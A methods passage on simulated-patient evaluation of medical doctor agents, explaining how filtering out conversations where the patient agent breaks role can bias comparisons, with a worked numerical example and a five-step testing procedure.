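Researchers can also let a consultation finish, then discard it if the patient agent played its role poorly. *Doctor-R1* applies two filters before its doctor agent learns from a conversation. One uses fixed rules to find phrases such as "As a large language model", and the other uses an LLM judge to score whether the patient kept to its persona and released information gradually. Together they rejected 13.82% of conversations, so keeping 100,000 would require generating about 116,000.

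Filtering removes the worst breaches from the data, but only if the filters recognise them. In one conversation that passed, the patient, a woman with stomach cancer, was supposed to reveal that she had vomited blood only when asked a specific question. When the doctor agent asked about blood in her stool, she did not answer the question but mentioned weight loss and vomiting blood. *Doctor-R1* presents this as correct disclosure, although a stricter rule would count both facts as leaks.

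In one rejected conversation, the doctor agent suggested that a man's dizziness might be BPPV, a common inner-ear disorder. The patient agent immediately accepted this and twice replied that it had "this BPPV thing". Because the doctor agent triggered this failure by naming the disease, a doctor agent that shares its guesses is likely to have more conversations rejected than one that does not.

Discarding consultations in which the patient breaks role can bias a comparison between doctor agents. Suppose two agents each see 500 easy and 500 difficult cases. If the patient never broke role, both would correctly diagnose 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the difficult ones, or 70% overall. The first agent rarely shares its guesses, and the patient breaks role in 4% of that agent's consultations. The second shares its guesses often, especially when it is unsure, and the patient breaks role in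 10% of that agent's easy cases and 50% of its difficult ones.

| | Agent that rarely shares guesses | Agent that often shares guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases: correct / kept | 432 / 480 | 405 / 450 |
| Difficult cases: correct / kept | 240 / 480 | 125 / 250 |
| Score after discarding | 672 / 960 (70.0%) | 530 / 700 (75.7%) |

The second agent gains 5.7 points without being better, because the filter mostly removes cases that the agent finds hard. The bias depends on the patient breaking its role more often in those cases. If the patient had broken its role in 30% of the second agent's easy cases and 30% of its hard ones, 350 of each would remain and the score would still be 70%.

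Rerunning each discarded case until it produces a clean conversation restores the original mix of cases and, in this example, would bring both scores back to 70%. Some bias may remain, because the clean runs of a case may be those in which the doctor agent happened to guess less.

Researchers can also count all the missing conversations as wrong, then all as right, to show how much they could change each score. The first agent's score would lie between 67.2% and 71.2%, and the second's between 53.0% and 83.0%. The second range is too wide to support a claim that the second agent is better.

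### A test procedure

Each method can fail or introduce errors, so researchers need to test the whole simulation with the methods switched on. It is practical to start with the steps that need the fewest resources.

1. **Write the rules.** For every fact in a case, state which agents may know it and whether the patient offers it freely, gives it on request or withholds it until a condition is met. Define the question that releases it as precisely as in the lisinopril case. Decide how the patient should answer questions that the record does not cover, and which exceptions its persona allows. Fix the rules, prompts and model versions before seeing any results.

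2. **Run scripted probes.** Put the same prepared questions to the patient agent many times. They should include a vague question, two questions at once, a false premise, a leading question and a direct guess at the diagnosis. Ask the results examiner for a test that is missing from the record, and give the marking examiner a transcript with a required step removed. If an agent passes a probe in 60 independent runs, its true failure rate on that probe is probably below 5%. An agent that fails often needs repair before anyone pays for full consultations.

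3. **Audit full conversations.** Probes miss failures that develop over many turns or depend on how a doctor agent talks. People should therefore read a random sample of consultations from every doctor agent, including some that the automatic judge did not flag, and use the sample to estimate the judge's errors. They should read the replies as the doctor agent received them, after any checks and retries, and count how often the software had to step in.

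4. **Swap simulators.** Replace the patient model, then separately the results examiner, and repeat the original set-up for comparison. If two doctor agents change places by more than the repeats can explain, their ranking depends on the simulator.

5. **Report breach rates for each doctor agent.** Give leaks, false denials and inventions separately, with their uncertainty, both per reply and per consultation. State how many conversations the filter removed for each doctor agent, and give the scores with and without them.
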